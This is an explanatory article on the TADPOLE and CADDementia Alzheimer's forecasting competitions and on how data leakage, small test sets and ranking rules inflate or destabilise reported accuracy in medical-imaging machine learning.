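They also made random forecasts from each person's last known values. For diagnosis, they randomly moved people to a worse category at the rate seen in earlier ADNI data. For the ADAS-Cog13, they added a random number between 0 and 7 to the last score. They repeated this many times and compared teams with the best result on each measure.

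Marinescu and colleagues report these results for forecasts from the full histories. For the last two columns, lower is better.

| Forecast | Diagnosis, MAUC | Diagnosis, balanced accuracy | ADAS-Cog13 error (points) | Ventricle error (% of skull volume) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog (overall winner) | 0.931 | 0.849 | 4.85 | 0.45 |
| EMC1 (second overall) | 0.898 | 0.811 | 6.05 | 0.41 |
| Repeat the last visit | 0.774 | 0.792 | 7.05 | 0.63 |
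| Mixed-effects model | 0.846 | 0.706 | 4.19 | 0.56 |
| Best random guess | 0.800 | 0.803 | 4.52 | 0.46 |
| Mean of all entries | 0.920 | 0.835 | 3.75 | 0.48 |
| Median of all entries | 0.925 | 0.857 | 5.12 | 0.38 |

Frog clearly beat the baselines at forecasting diagnosis, along with every other team except Threedays, whose MAUC of 0.921 was not significantly lower. Threedays used age, sex, the last diagnosis, cognitive tests, a gene test and a few other personal details, but no brain scans. ARAMIS-Pascal, which had the best balanced accuracy at 0.850, did use brain scans.

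The best program's lead over a baseline that repeats each patient's last diagnosis depends heavily on the measure. The baseline gives only yes/no answers, which lowers its MAUC. The gap is much smaller on balanced accuracy, where the baseline scores 0.792 and the best program scores 0.849.

In a short paper on the results, Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the new methods correctly diagnose more than half of the people whom the best baseline got wrong. They infer this from the MAUC, which was 0.164 short of a perfect 1 for the best baseline available to teams and 0.069 short for Frog. But the MAUC does not measure how many diagnoses are wrong. The shortfall in balanced accuracy fell by only about a quarter, from 0.208 to 0.151.

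Some teams did well by forecasting little change. Team Sunshine entered two versions of its program, one of which forecast no change in diagnosis for anyone who was normal or had AD. That version had an MAUC of 0.845, against 0.825 for the other. Team Orange programmed a clinician's decision rules for how soon a person would get worse, and its diagnosis scores were the same as those from repeating each person's last diagnosis. Its rules probably predicted almost no changes within the test period.

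On the ADAS-Cog13, the best team had an error of 4.70 points, worse than the best random guess. The mixed-effects model did beat the random guesses, with an error of 4.19, but the organisers found this version only while evaluating the entries. The version they had given teams beforehand, which also used the APOE gene, had an error of 4.75.

The random guesses also had a useful prediction built in. They added between 0 and 7 points, or 3.5 on average, so they forecast that nearly everyone would get worse. Most of the teams' forecasts were too low, so a modest upward shift improved accuracy more than anything the teams' programs had learned about individuals.

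Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the scores are hard to forecast because staff give the test slightly differently, people improve with practice, and 1.4 years is a short time. Drug trials often count a change of 4 points as a response to treatment, so the organisers consider an average error below 4 a sensible target. Only the forecast made by averaging all the entries reached it.

EMC1 forecast ventricle volume with an error of 0.41, well below the best baseline's 0.56. Its program estimated the order in which measurements become abnormal in Alzheimer's disease. It used that order to work out how far each person's disease had advanced and how fast, then forecast ventricle volume from the person's age and stage of disease. Even here, the best random guess came fairly close, with an error of 0.46, and Frog's 0.45 was barely better than that guess.

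### How Frog worked

Frog was a team of three at the drug company Genentech. Most learning methods need the same inputs for everybody, but ADNI volunteers have different numbers of visits, and many visits lack some tests. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Frog's program with a member of the original team and explain in *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models* how it solved this problem.

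1. Frog replaced each person's history with a summary. Suppose a woman scored 29, 27 and 28 on the MMSE at three yearly visits. Her summary contains the latest score (28), the lowest (27), the highest (29), the latest change (up one point in a year) and how long ago she had each score. Frog did the same for brain volumes and other measurements. The summary has the same length after two visits as after ten, and a missed test leaves few gaps.
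2. It made many training examples from each person. With four visits, it could use the first to forecast the second, third or fourth, the first two to forecast the third or fourth, and the first three to forecast the fourth. That makes six examples, and a person with eight visits supplies 28.
3. It trained the forecasts by gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that the earlier trees have left.
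4. It trained separate models for each target and for different distances into the future. For diagnosis, one model covered the first eight months, another the months from 9 to 15, and so on up to more than five years. Measurements from MRI mattered more in the models for longer periods.

Frog won overall, despite placing tenth on ventricles, because no other team did well on all three targets. The runner-up, EMC1, was the best on ventricles, but its error on the ADAS-Cog13 was 1.2 points larger than Frog's, which put it about 20 places lower on that target. Much of Frog's lead therefore came from the ADAS-Cog13, which no team could forecast better than chance.

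The type of method seems to have mattered little. The top three entries on diagnosis used gradient boosting, random forests and a support vector machine, and the best entry built on a neural network came fifth overall. Marinescu and colleagues found that diagnosis forecasts tended to be better when teams used spinal fluid tests or diffusion MRI. The organisers advise caution about this finding because they compared 21 characteristics across fewer than 50 entries, only five of which used diffusion MRI.

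### Why averaging all the entries did so well

The organisers also combined all the teams' forecasts by taking their mean and, separately, their median. Either the mean or the median came first on balanced accuracy, the ADAS-Cog13 and ventricles, and the median came close behind Frog on MAUC.

Averaging helps when programs make different mistakes. If one program forecasts a score 3 points too high and another 2 points too low, their average is only half a point too high. Marinescu and colleagues found that most programs were consistently too high or consistently too low across nearly all the people. This is probably because the test volunteers had grown older, and each program extrapolated to older ages differently. Those with MCI averaged 79 at the test visits, against 73 in the training data.

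The mean of the forecasts probably did well on the ADAS-Cog13 partly by luck. Its error was 3.75, compared with 5.12 for the median, even though extreme forecasts affect the mean more and two entries were wrong by more than 27 points on average. Those two entries almost certainly forecast scores that were too high, since most of the people had low scores to begin with. Most other forecasts were too low, so a few very high ones would have pulled the mean towards the right answer. The median did better than the mean on ventricles and on both measures of diagnosis. A doctor or drug company would have had to choose between the mean and the median before knowing the results.

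### Only 18 people got worse

Of the 213 people with a diagnosis at the test visits, nine had gone from normal to MCI, nine had developed AD, and the rest had not got worse. A program can therefore score well on classifying people without being good at predicting who will decline, which is what a doctor or a drug company wants to know.

Suppose a program had correctly picked out 12 of the 18. That is 67%, but with so few people the true rate could be very different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range:

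(12 + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(12 × 6 ÷ 18 + 0.96)) ÷ (18 + 3.84)

The 95% interval runs from 44% to 84%, so the program might miss more than half of the people who decline, or only one in six. To narrow the interval to about ten points either side, the organisers would need around 85 people who had got worse. At the rate of decline seen in TADPOLE, they would have to follow about 1,000 volunteers. Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge that few people got worse in TADPOLE, and planned to repeat the evaluation once ADNI had collected more visits.

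The baseline scores suggest the test measured more than the ability to forecast decline. If those 18 changes had been the only differences between the old and new diagnoses, repeating the last diagnosis would have had a balanced accuracy of about 0.91. That method scored 0.792, so the diagnoses must have differed for many other people. Some had presumably moved from MCI back to normal, and others may have had a doubtful diagnosis originally. The team GlassFrog, whose three entries shared fourth place on diagnosis, used a model that allows for errors in earlier diagnoses. Part of the better teams' advantage may have come from recognising which earlier diagnoses were unreliable.

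A later version of the method from Threedays, the runner-up on diagnosis, gives a more direct idea of how hard it is to identify people who will decline. In *Random forest prediction of Alzheimer’s disease using pairwise selection*, Moore, Lyons and Gallacher (2019) tested it on the practice leaderboard, which had 110 people and 417 later diagnoses, some of them seven years ahead. None of these people had AD at the start, so every AD diagnosis was a case of decline.

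| Actual later diagnosis | Number | Forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 195 | 99% |
| MCI | 150 | 59% |
| AD | 72 | 29% |

The program forecast MCI for most of the AD cases it missed. Moore and colleagues point out that it had to get the timing of each change roughly right over several years, which is harder than TADPOLE's final test. The program's three most important inputs included the last known diagnosis and the volunteer's ADNI identification number, which a patient in a clinic does not have.

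### Forecasts from a single visit

A company recruiting for a drug trial rarely has years of records on each candidate. On the full histories, the best single entry, Frog, had an MAUC of 0.931 on diagnosis. With only the latest visit to work from (D3), the best single entry, from IBM's research laboratory in Australia, had 0.905. Averaging all the entries' forecasts gave 0.920 on the full histories and 0.917 on the latest visit alone. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that little is lost, but they compare that 0.917 with Frog's 0.931, an average of many programs with a single one.

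Individual programs varied more. GlassFrog's MAUC fell only from 0.902 to 0.897, but EMC1's fell from 0.898 to 0.705. EMC1's method depends on estimating how fast a person is changing, which is hard to do with data from only one visit.

Ventricle forecasts also got worse, partly because only a quarter of the single visits included an MRI scan. The best error rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the mean and median forecasts did worse, with errors above 0.7. On the ADAS-Cog13, the mixed-effects model again beat every team. The best team on that test was CyberBrains, from a Romanian secondary school, which used simple linear formulas with only five inputs.

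### People outside ADNI

Marinescu and colleagues checked the results on two other groups. AIBL, the Australian study of ageing, supplied 399 people with follow-up diagnoses. A trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, supplied people with AD who had follow-up test scores or scans. Because the organisers could not run the teams' programs on the new data, they matched each new person to an ADNI volunteer of similar sex, diagnosis, age and test scores, and used the forecast that each program had made for that volunteer.

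On diagnosis, Frog's MAUC fell from 0.931 to 0.835, while the median of all entries fell less, from 0.925 to 0.864. Repeating the last diagnosis scored 0.787. In the DHA trial, Frog had the largest ventricle error of any method compared, 0.92 against 0.35 for the median, although only about 90 participants had scans. The mean of all entries, which had predicted ADAS-Cog13 so well in ADNI, now had an error of 7.45 points, compared with 6.39 for the median. These figures are weak evidence of how Frog itself would perform, since a forecast borrowed from a similar person is bound to be worse than one made for the actual person.

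Zhang and colleagues trained their reconstruction of Frog on 2,111 people in ADNI and tested it on 2,312 people in other studies. They used the first half of each person's visits to forecast the second half, and replaced the ADAS-Cog13 with the shorter MMSE because some of the studies had not used the ADAS-Cog13. They also tried a variant of Frog that kept the same summaries of each person's history but replaced the separate models with one neural network.

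| Group | People | Original Frog, MAUC on diagnosis | Neural-network variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 2,111 | 0.942 | 0.946 |
| AIBL, Australia | 402 | 0.889 | 0.911 |
| MACC, Singapore memory clinics | 650 | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| OASIS, United States | 1,260 | 0.702 | 0.794 |

The two versions performed almost equally in ADNI, so a leaderboard could not have shown a meaningful difference between them. In OASIS the difference was large, and the original was the worst of the five programs tested. Several differences between the datasets could matter, including that only 27 of the 1,260 people in OASIS had MCI at the start and 72% of its visits had no MRI measurements.

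The result from Singapore is encouraging because these were memory-clinic patients, some with vascular disease. But 38% of them already had dementia at the start, and people with dementia rarely change class, so their later diagnosis is easy to forecast. None of the five programs was a baseline that simply repeated the last diagnosis, so it is unclear how much of the 0.960 score comes from forecasting change.

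### Newer programs on the same data

Researchers continued to submit forecasts for the same 219 people through TADPOLE's website after the prizes were awarded. *Predicting Alzheimer's disease progression using deep recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes MinimalRNN, a small neural network that processes a person's visits in order and fills gaps in the records with its own forecasts. It ranked second when its developers published it. In the 2025 comparison, it had an MAUC of 0.916 for diagnosis within ADNI, below all three versions of Frog that Zhang and colleagues tested.

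Teams entered the original contest before the test visits had taken place, so they could not have seen the results. Later entries lack that protection, because the visits are now complete and researchers can get the data from ADNI's website. The original scores are reproducible. *Explainable AI toward understanding the performance of the top three TADPOLE Challenge* (2022) reran the organisers' baselines on separately prepared data and got results close to the published ones.

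TADPOLE's data have also been used to train models for other groups of patients. *Multi-dimensional attention framework for personalised Alzheimer's disease progression prediction* (2026) tests several kinds of network on TADPOLE's data, then on people with Down syndrome and on families with inherited Alzheimer's mutations. Both groups are at high genetic risk and fall ill much younger. Because each has only about 400 people, some of the networks are trained on TADPOLE's data first.

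### Choosing people for drug trials

TADPOLE's organisers mainly wanted to help drug trials. It is hard to show that a drug slows decline if most of a trial's participants would have stayed well without it. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that forecasts of diagnosis and ventricle volume are now accurate enough to help choose participants.

The competition measured the accuracy of forecasts and did not simulate a trial, but the size of a trial is easy to estimate. Suppose that 10% of the available volunteers would get worse during the trial, close to the 8% in TADPOLE, and that the drug prevents a quarter of those cases. With the same 80% power and 5% significance level as in the MIRIAD calculation, the number of people needed in each group is

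N = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

where p is the share who get worse without the drug and q the share who get worse with it. Now suppose that a program wrongly flags 15% of the people who would stay stable, and that the company admits only people whom the program flags. The columns use the middle and the two ends of the interval for a program that finds 12 of 18.

| | No program | Finds 44% | Finds 67% | Finds 84% |
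|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would get worse | 10% | 25% | 33% | 38% |
| Participants per group | 2,000 | 700 | 470 | 380 |
| People to assess for the whole trial | 4,000 | 7,800 | 4,600 | 3,400 |

Even the weakest of these programs would cut the trial to about a third of its size, which supports the organisers' claim. Fewer people would take an experimental drug and need years of follow-up. But the company would first have to find and test many people it then turned away, and that number nearly doubles with the weakest program. Too few people in TADPOLE declined for its results to show which column is closest to the truth.

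Trial designers can also select people more simply, for instance by admitting only those with MCI and amyloid in the brain. A forecasting program has to improve on that method, and the organisers did not compare the two. A program that works less well outside ADNI, as Frog did in OASIS, would save less.

Marinescu and colleagues also argue that the poor forecasts of the ADAS-Cog13 cast doubt on using cognitive tests to choose trial participants and to judge whether a drug works. The doubt about choosing participants follows from the results, but the doubt about judging drugs is less convincing. A trial compares the averages of two groups, and much of the noise that spoils a forecast for one person cancels out in an average over hundreds. A trial that uses an unreliable test needs more participants, but it can still detect a difference between the groups.

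Researchers have since estimated the gain with AD Course Map, a program that assumes each measurement follows an S-shaped curve over the course of the disease and adjusts the timing and speed for each person. Its developers wrote in *AD Course Map charts Alzheimer’s disease progression* (2021) that it "still needs to be shown" whether selecting participants by predicted decline gives trials more power. *Forecasting individual progression trajectories in Alzheimer’s disease* (2023) tested the idea on data from more than 4,600 people on four continents. Selecting people predicted to decline reduced the number of participants needed by 38 to 50%, depending on the stage of disease, the length of the trial and the outcome measured. The program worked best at the earliest stages, and the researchers found no bias by sex or region. The trial was hypothetical, so these figures do not account for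 the difficulty of recruiting volunteers.

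## How much of a high score, or a first place, is real?

CADDementia's winner diagnosed 63% of people correctly, yet researchers who test their own programs still report much higher figures. *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection* (Resen, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 studies of neural networks that detect AD from MRI. Studies that distinguished people with AD from cognitively normal people consistently reported accuracy above 90%, most often on ADNI data. Accuracy was about 70 to 85% when researchers sorted people into three classes (AD, MCI and cognitively normal) or predicted which people with MCI would develop dementia.

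Part of the gap between benchmark scores and clinical use comes from the easier two-way classification task, and part comes from testing models on data from the same hospitals that supplied their training data. Faulty testing and luck probably explain much of the rest, and luck also affects who wins a competition.

### The same person in training and test

Data leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the program during training. In dementia research it often happens when researchers cut scans into slices. An MRI scan is a stack of flat images, and many neural networks take flat images as input, so each slice can serve as a separate training example.

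Suppose a researcher takes 10 slices from each of 200 people's brain scans, shuffles the 2,000 slices and puts 80% of them in the training set. For any slice in the test set, the chance that the other nine slices from the same person are also in the test set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Almost everyone in the test set is therefore also in the training set. Neighbouring slices of one brain look nearly the same, so the network can learn to recognise a person and output that person's label without learning anything about the disease. This doesn't help in a clinic, where every patient is new to the network.

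Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much leakage matters. They trained three networks to tell AD from normal, using scans of people from ADNI and OASIS. One version kept all of a person's slices in the same set, while the other shuffled the slices regardless of whose they were.

| Data | Accuracy with each person in one set only | Accuracy with shuffled slices |
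|---|---|---|
| ADNI, 200 people | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| OASIS, 200 people | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| OASIS, 34 people | 54–57% | 99% |
| OASIS, 200 people, random labels | 49–53% | 94–96% |

For the last row, Yagis and colleagues gave each person a random label, so the scans contained no information about the labels. With shuffled slices, the networks still appeared to be about 95% accurate. The row for 34 people is also worrying, because with less data the true accuracy fell while the apparent accuracy stayed near perfect. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned networks might have done better in the test without shuffled slices, which would narrow the gap between apparent and true accuracy.

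Whole three-dimensional scans can leak in the same way. ADNI scans its volunteers repeatedly over several years, so a researcher who splits the data by scan rather than by person will put scans of the same person in both the training and test sets. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which this mistake raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

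Some leaks are harder to spot. Researchers may choose the most useful measurements, or make altered copies of the images to get more training data, before setting the test cases aside. They may choose the program's settings by how well they work on the test set. Or they may train a network to tell AD from normal, then retrain it to tell MCI from normal and test it on some of the same normal people it first trained on.

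The diagnostic label can also leak through the inputs, as it did through the MMSE in MCI Neuroimaging. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) notes that ADNI's diagnostic criteria include cognitive scores.

### How many published results have this problem?

Wen and colleagues checked 32 studies that used convolutional neural networks to classify AD from MRI. Six clearly had leakage, and another ten described their methods too vaguely to rule it out. The studies with no sign of leakage reported accuracies of 76 to 91% for AD against normal. The others reported 85 to 100%.

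Other researchers have tried to repeat some of the near-perfect results. One team reported 99% for AD against normal and published its code, but two other groups who ran the code got 82%. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes an attempt to reproduce a study of functional MRI, which records brain activity. The original study had reported 99.99% for telling early MCI from AD. The replication came closer to the original results only when slices from the same person were in both sets, and even then it reached just 80% on that task.

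Wen and colleagues then built their own networks and set aside test groups that they did not use until after peer review. On the ADNI test group, balanced accuracy was 76 to 89% for telling AD from normal and 69 to 74% for predicting which people with MCI would develop dementia. A support vector machine, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best networks on both tasks.

They also created a leak on purpose by shuffling slices. The leaky network scored 100% during development and 75% on the untouched ADNI group, while the same type of network without the leak scored 79% and 76%. The leak therefore did little harm to the network itself, and mainly made it look better during development than it was.

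Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, sorted 44 studies by their risk of leakage.

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Reported accuracy | Average | Tested on an independent dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% | 5 |
| Moderate | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% | 2 |
| High | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% | 0 |

The comparison is rough, because some of the 44 studies used recordings of brain waves or speech instead of MRI, and an easier task can also raise the score. But the pattern agrees with the experiments by Yagis and by Wen, who changed only how they split the data.

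Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. But the 67% is two out of three studies, too few to show much about the earlier period. Sorting the six high-risk studies by date shows that about one in ten studies since 2020 was high-risk, with no clear trend.

Researchers still often fail to report how they split their data. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* found that about 31% of the studies it reviewed cut images into slices or patches, and that few of these reported whether they had kept each person's images in one set. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* (October 2026) lists nine earlier studies that sorted MRI scans into four stages of dementia. All nine split their data by slice, and none reported how it controlled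 leakage. Some researchers are now correcting older work. *ADD-Net+* (2026) rebuilt a published program for staging Alzheimer's disease because the original evaluation had a leakage risk.

### Why larger studies report lower accuracy

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, combined 478 studies on diagnosing or predicting Alzheimer's disease. Studies with more people tended to report lower accuracy, particularly for predicting which people with MCI would get worse. This is the opposite of what we would expect, because a program usually improves with more training data.

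Chance can produce this pattern if good results are more likely to reach a journal. Suppose 20 research groups each build a program that is really 75% accurate, and each group tests its program on 40 people. The typical error in each group's result is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40) = 0.068

or about 7 percentage points. Some groups will be lucky, and the best of the 20 results will typically be around 88%. If each group tests on 1,000 people instead, the typical error is 1.4 points and the best result will be around 78%. Readers who see only the best results would conclude that programs tested on 40 people are ten points better, although all of them are equally good.

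There is some evidence for this kind of selection in computer science generally. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite an analysis of 410 widely downloaded papers, which found significant results in 97% of those that used significance tests. More than 3% of the researchers' ideas probably failed.

A single research team can produce the same effect by trying 20 versions of its program and reporting the best one. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) warns that such arbitrary choices easily raise the measured accuracy without improving results on new people. It also estimates the error in accuracy at about 10 percentage points either way for a typical brain-imaging study of 100 people. Researchers often underestimate this error because they judge it by how much the results vary between rounds of cross-validation. The rounds reuse the same people, so their results vary less than results from separate groups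 of people would.

Research on depression shows how much scores can vary between small test groups. *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) describes a trained program that was tested repeatedly on different groups of 50 people. Its accuracy averaged 66% but ranged from 48 to 88%. A dummy program that ignored the scans scored anywhere from 10 to 100% on groups of ten.

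Another, less worrying explanation for the drop in accuracy is that large studies include more varied patients and scanners, which makes the task harder and closer to that of a real clinic. Varoquaux and Cheplygina also found real progress among studies with large samples, with later ones doing better than earlier ones.

### Testing on ADNI again and again

Thirty of the 44 studies that Young and colleagues reviewed used ADNI, so many research groups have been training and testing on largely the same people.

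Varoquaux and Cheplygina warn that when many researchers test methods on one dataset, some methods will do well by chance. Other researchers may then build on those methods. Suppose a newcomer starts from the published program with the best ADNI score and tests her improved version on ADNI. Even if she keeps her own test group separate, the earlier researchers may have used those same people to choose the method she started from. Wen and colleagues did not count this as leakage in their review, because most studies don't describe how they arrived at their design.

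The size of the effect is uncertain. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite an analysis of competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, which suggests that this kind of overfitting is a smaller problem when the test set has at least several thousand cases. ADNI test groups are much smaller. However, Wen and colleagues' best network scored 88% during development and 89% on the untouched ADNI group, so their study shows no sign of overfitting.

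Testing on other data doesn't settle the question either. Wen and colleagues' programs scored only 61 to 73% at telling AD from normal in OASIS, but OASIS has different entry criteria and volunteers, so the drop could have happened even if nobody had used ADNI before. TADPOLE avoided the problem by collecting forecasts before the visits they were scored on took place.

### How far could luck move the CADDementia winner?

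Even with a perfectly hidden test set, the score depends on which patients happen to be in it. The 95% margin of error for CADDementia's winner, with 63% accuracy on 354 scans, is

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 354) = 0.050

The program's accuracy on many similar patients could therefore plausibly be from 58 to 68%. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 249 competitions from 2018 to 2023 and found that the median test set for classification tasks had 200 cases. With 200 cases, the same accuracy would have a margin of about 7 points either way.

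The second-placed entry scored 59.9%, which is inside the winner's range, but the two programs could still differ in accuracy. Both diagnosed the same 354 people, so a test set with many difficult patients would lower both scores together. The comparison should therefore count how often each program was right when the other was wrong.

The winner got 223 people right and the runner-up 212, a lead of 11. If the winner alone was right on 36 people and the runner-up alone on 25, 61 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the lead could easily be luck. If those numbers were instead 16 and 5, 21 tosses would give a split at least that uneven only about three times in 100. The lead is 11 people in both cases, so a table of accuracies is not enough to tell whether the winner was really better.

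### Ranking the teams a thousand times

Organisers can use a method called bootstrapping to check how much a ranking depends on the particular test cases. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, describe how it works:

1. Take the list of test cases, for example 354 people, with every program's result for each person.
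2. Draw 354 people from the list at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some people will appear two or three times and others not at all. On average about 63% of the people appear at least once.
3. Rank the programs on this new list, using the competition's normal rules.
4. Repeat the last two steps 1,000 times or so, and count how often each program takes each place.

If the winner comes first in 990 of the 1,000 rankings, its place is secure. If it comes first in only 300 and two others win most of the rest, the top three are too close to separate.

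Wiesenfarth and colleagues invented two competitions to show why bootstrapping is useful. Each has five programs and 50 test cases. In the first, the programs' score ranges don't overlap, so the best program wins on every case. In the second, all the scores come from the same distribution, so any difference between programs is luck. Both competitions produce the same final ranking, but bootstrapping distinguishes them because the order stays the same in every resample of the first and changes between resamples of the second.

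Another approach is to run a significance test on every pair of programs and rank those that don't clearly differ as tied. With many pairs, some will appear to differ by chance, so the organisers have to make the tests stricter. Wiesenfarth and colleagues add that a test set may be too small to reveal a real difference.

Bootstrapping shows how the ranking might change with other patients of the same kind, but it cannot show what would happen at a hospital with different patients or scanners.

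### How the rules can pick the winner

In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018), Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues studied all 150 biomedical image analysis competitions they could find up to 2016. Organisers reported how they had calculated the ranks for only 36% of the tasks, and reported a statistical test for 6%. The researchers then collected the results of competitions held in 2015 in which teams outlined structures on images, and ranked the programs again under different rules.

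An invented example shows why the rules matter. Two programs each outline a tumour in three patients, and the organisers give each outline a Dice score, which measures its overlap with the correct outline.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Program B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Program B wins if the organisers compare means, and A wins if they compare medians. A also wins if they rank the programs separately for each patient and then combine the ranks, because it is better on two of the three patients. Without patient 3 in the test set, A would have won under all three rules.

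In the real competitions, Maier-Hein and colleagues found that the winner could change with

- the exact version of the measure. One common measure is the largest gap between the program's outline and the correct one. A variant ignores the worst 5% of the gaps, so that a single stray point doesn't decide the result. In one task, the program that came last of ten on the original measure came first on the variant.
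- the person who drew the correct answer. Some tasks had outlines by several people, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of them. Using a different person's outlines changed the ranking in 15% of the comparisons when the researchers ranked by Dice score, and in 46 to 62% when they used the two gap measures.
- a single test case. In one task, leaving out one case at a time was enough to put 67% of the losing teams in first place at some point.
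- results that a team did not submit. Some organisers ignored missing results when they calculated the average, so a team could gain by leaving out its worst cases. A quarter of the 419 losing programs would have won if their teams had submitted only the most plausible results.

With bootstrapping, the winner by Dice score kept first place in only 21% of these tasks, and the winners by the two gap measures did so in 11% and 9%. Rankings were more stable when organisers combined the scores before ranking, using the mean instead of the median.

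These figures probably overstate the problem for dementia competitions. The median task in the 150 competitions had 20 test cases, while the dementia competitions up to 2019 had between 69 and 1,762 people, so one unusual patient affects the results less. Rankings still depend on the measure, though. In TADPOLE, Frog came first on diagnosis by MAUC but not by balanced accuracy.

### Public and final leaderboards

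Kaggle competitions offer a way to check for luck, because each program gets one score on the public leaderboard and another on the private cases that decide the ranking. Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared the two scores in eight medical-imaging contests.

For each contest, they measured how much the difference between public and private scores varied across programs, and called this the evaluation noise. They compared it with the winner's lead over the program at the edge of the top 10%. That program might be in about 130th place, since Kaggle contests in medical imaging typically have over a thousand participants, according to Reinke and colleagues.

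In five of the eight contests, including ones on lung cancer, schizophrenia and bleeding in the brain, the noise was larger than the winner's lead. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, the programs' scores dropped between the public and private sets by more than the winner's lead, probably because the teams had tuned their programs too closely to the public cases. The winner's lead was larger than the noise in only two contests, on COVID-19 and on outlining nerves.

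The comparison is somewhat unfair to the winners. The noise comes from both sets, but only the private set decides the ranking, so the private scores alone are less noisy than the figure suggests. Even so, a difference this small can span more than a hundred places on a leaderboard.

### Claims to have beaten the best method

Competition organisers at least test everyone on the same data. In ordinary papers, researchers usually compare a new program with a few older ones and print the best score in bold. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) covers all 221 papers on outlining structures in medical images from the 2023 MICCAI conference. More than half gave no indication of how much the results varied, and only one gave a confidence interval.

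The researchers estimated the missing confidence intervals from the average score and the number of test cases, because the spread of Dice scores in an earlier competition had followed the average quite closely. They checked the method on 56 other competitions, then applied it to the 77 papers that gave enough information. The typical interval was 0.03 wide, while the typical gap between the best and second-best programs was 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the second-best program's average was inside the best program's interval.

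As in CADDementia, an overlap like this does not prove that two programs are equally good. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues dealt with that problem by estimating how often two programs are right on the same cases. They used this estimate, the published scores and the size of the test set to calculate the probability that a new program was not really better than the runner-up.

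| Papers from the 2023 conference | Classification | Outlining |
|---|---|---|
| Papers studied | 126 | 221 |
| Ran a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| More than a 5% chance that the claim is false | 86% | 53% |
| More than a 30% chance that the claim is false | 58% | 25% |

Over 80% of the papers claimed to beat earlier methods. The typical classification paper reported a gain of one percentage point on 500 test images. The researchers calculate that a gain this small needs at least eight times as many images to be convincing. Classification did worse than outlining because each image gives only a right or wrong answer, while an outline gives information about every point in the image.

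They did not have the original predictions, so they took the overlap between programs from other datasets, including a private one. The conclusions held when they assumed more or less overlap. A 30% chance of being wrong means a 70% chance that the new program is better, so many of the claims may be true, but the papers don't contain enough evidence to tell which ones.

### What a hidden test set solves

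A hidden test set prevents most of the inflation described above. A team cannot train on test patients whose diagnoses it has never seen, and it cannot quietly drop a bad result. In MCI Neuroimaging, Sørensen and Nielsen estimated their accuracy at about 15 points above what they achieved on the real hidden patients, and an ordinary paper might have published that estimate as the result. Yagis and colleagues recommend blind testing in open competitions for this reason. Teams also increasingly hand over their programs instead of their predictions. Reinke and colleagues found that 75% of competition tasks required this in 2023.

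The winner's score is probably still a little too high, because it is the highest of many scores that all contain some luck. A public leaderboard can also inflate scores, because teams can tune their programs to the cases it uses.

A first place is less certain than the score, but groups of places can be quite stable. In Maier-Hein and colleagues' study, each task had on average seven or eight losing teams. In the typical task, only 15% of them, or about one team, came first in at least 1% of the bootstrap rankings, so the winner usually had one serious rival and the others were clearly behind. In a few tasks, though, every team came first in some of the rankings.

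In CADDementia, too, the winner was almost certainly better than the middle of the field, but it is much less certain that it was better than the runner-up. The program in the middle of the ranking classified about 189 people correctly, 34 fewer than the winner. Even if the two programs' mistakes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on about 174 people, and luck alone would produce a lead of 34 or more only about once in 100 times. A lucky lead is somewhat more likely than that because the winner was the best of 29 entries. A research group looking for a method to build on would do well to choose among the top few entries for other reasons, such as speed or how well they work on different scanners.

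### When a real difference is too small to matter

A large enough test set can show that almost any two programs differ. Suppose an old program gets 85% of 10,000 scans right and a new one gets 86%. They disagree on 1,000 scans, and the new one is right on 550 of them. The difference is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, so the new program is almost certainly better. A clinic that sees 300 new patients a year would get about three more correct answers each year.

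To deal with this, Christodoulou and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers borrow the superiority margin from drug trials. Before the test, researchers decide how large an improvement must be to make a difference to patients, and afterward they check whether the whole interval is above that threshold. If a clinic needs at least five points to justify the cost of changing its software, the new program fails, because the top of its interval is only 1.6 points.

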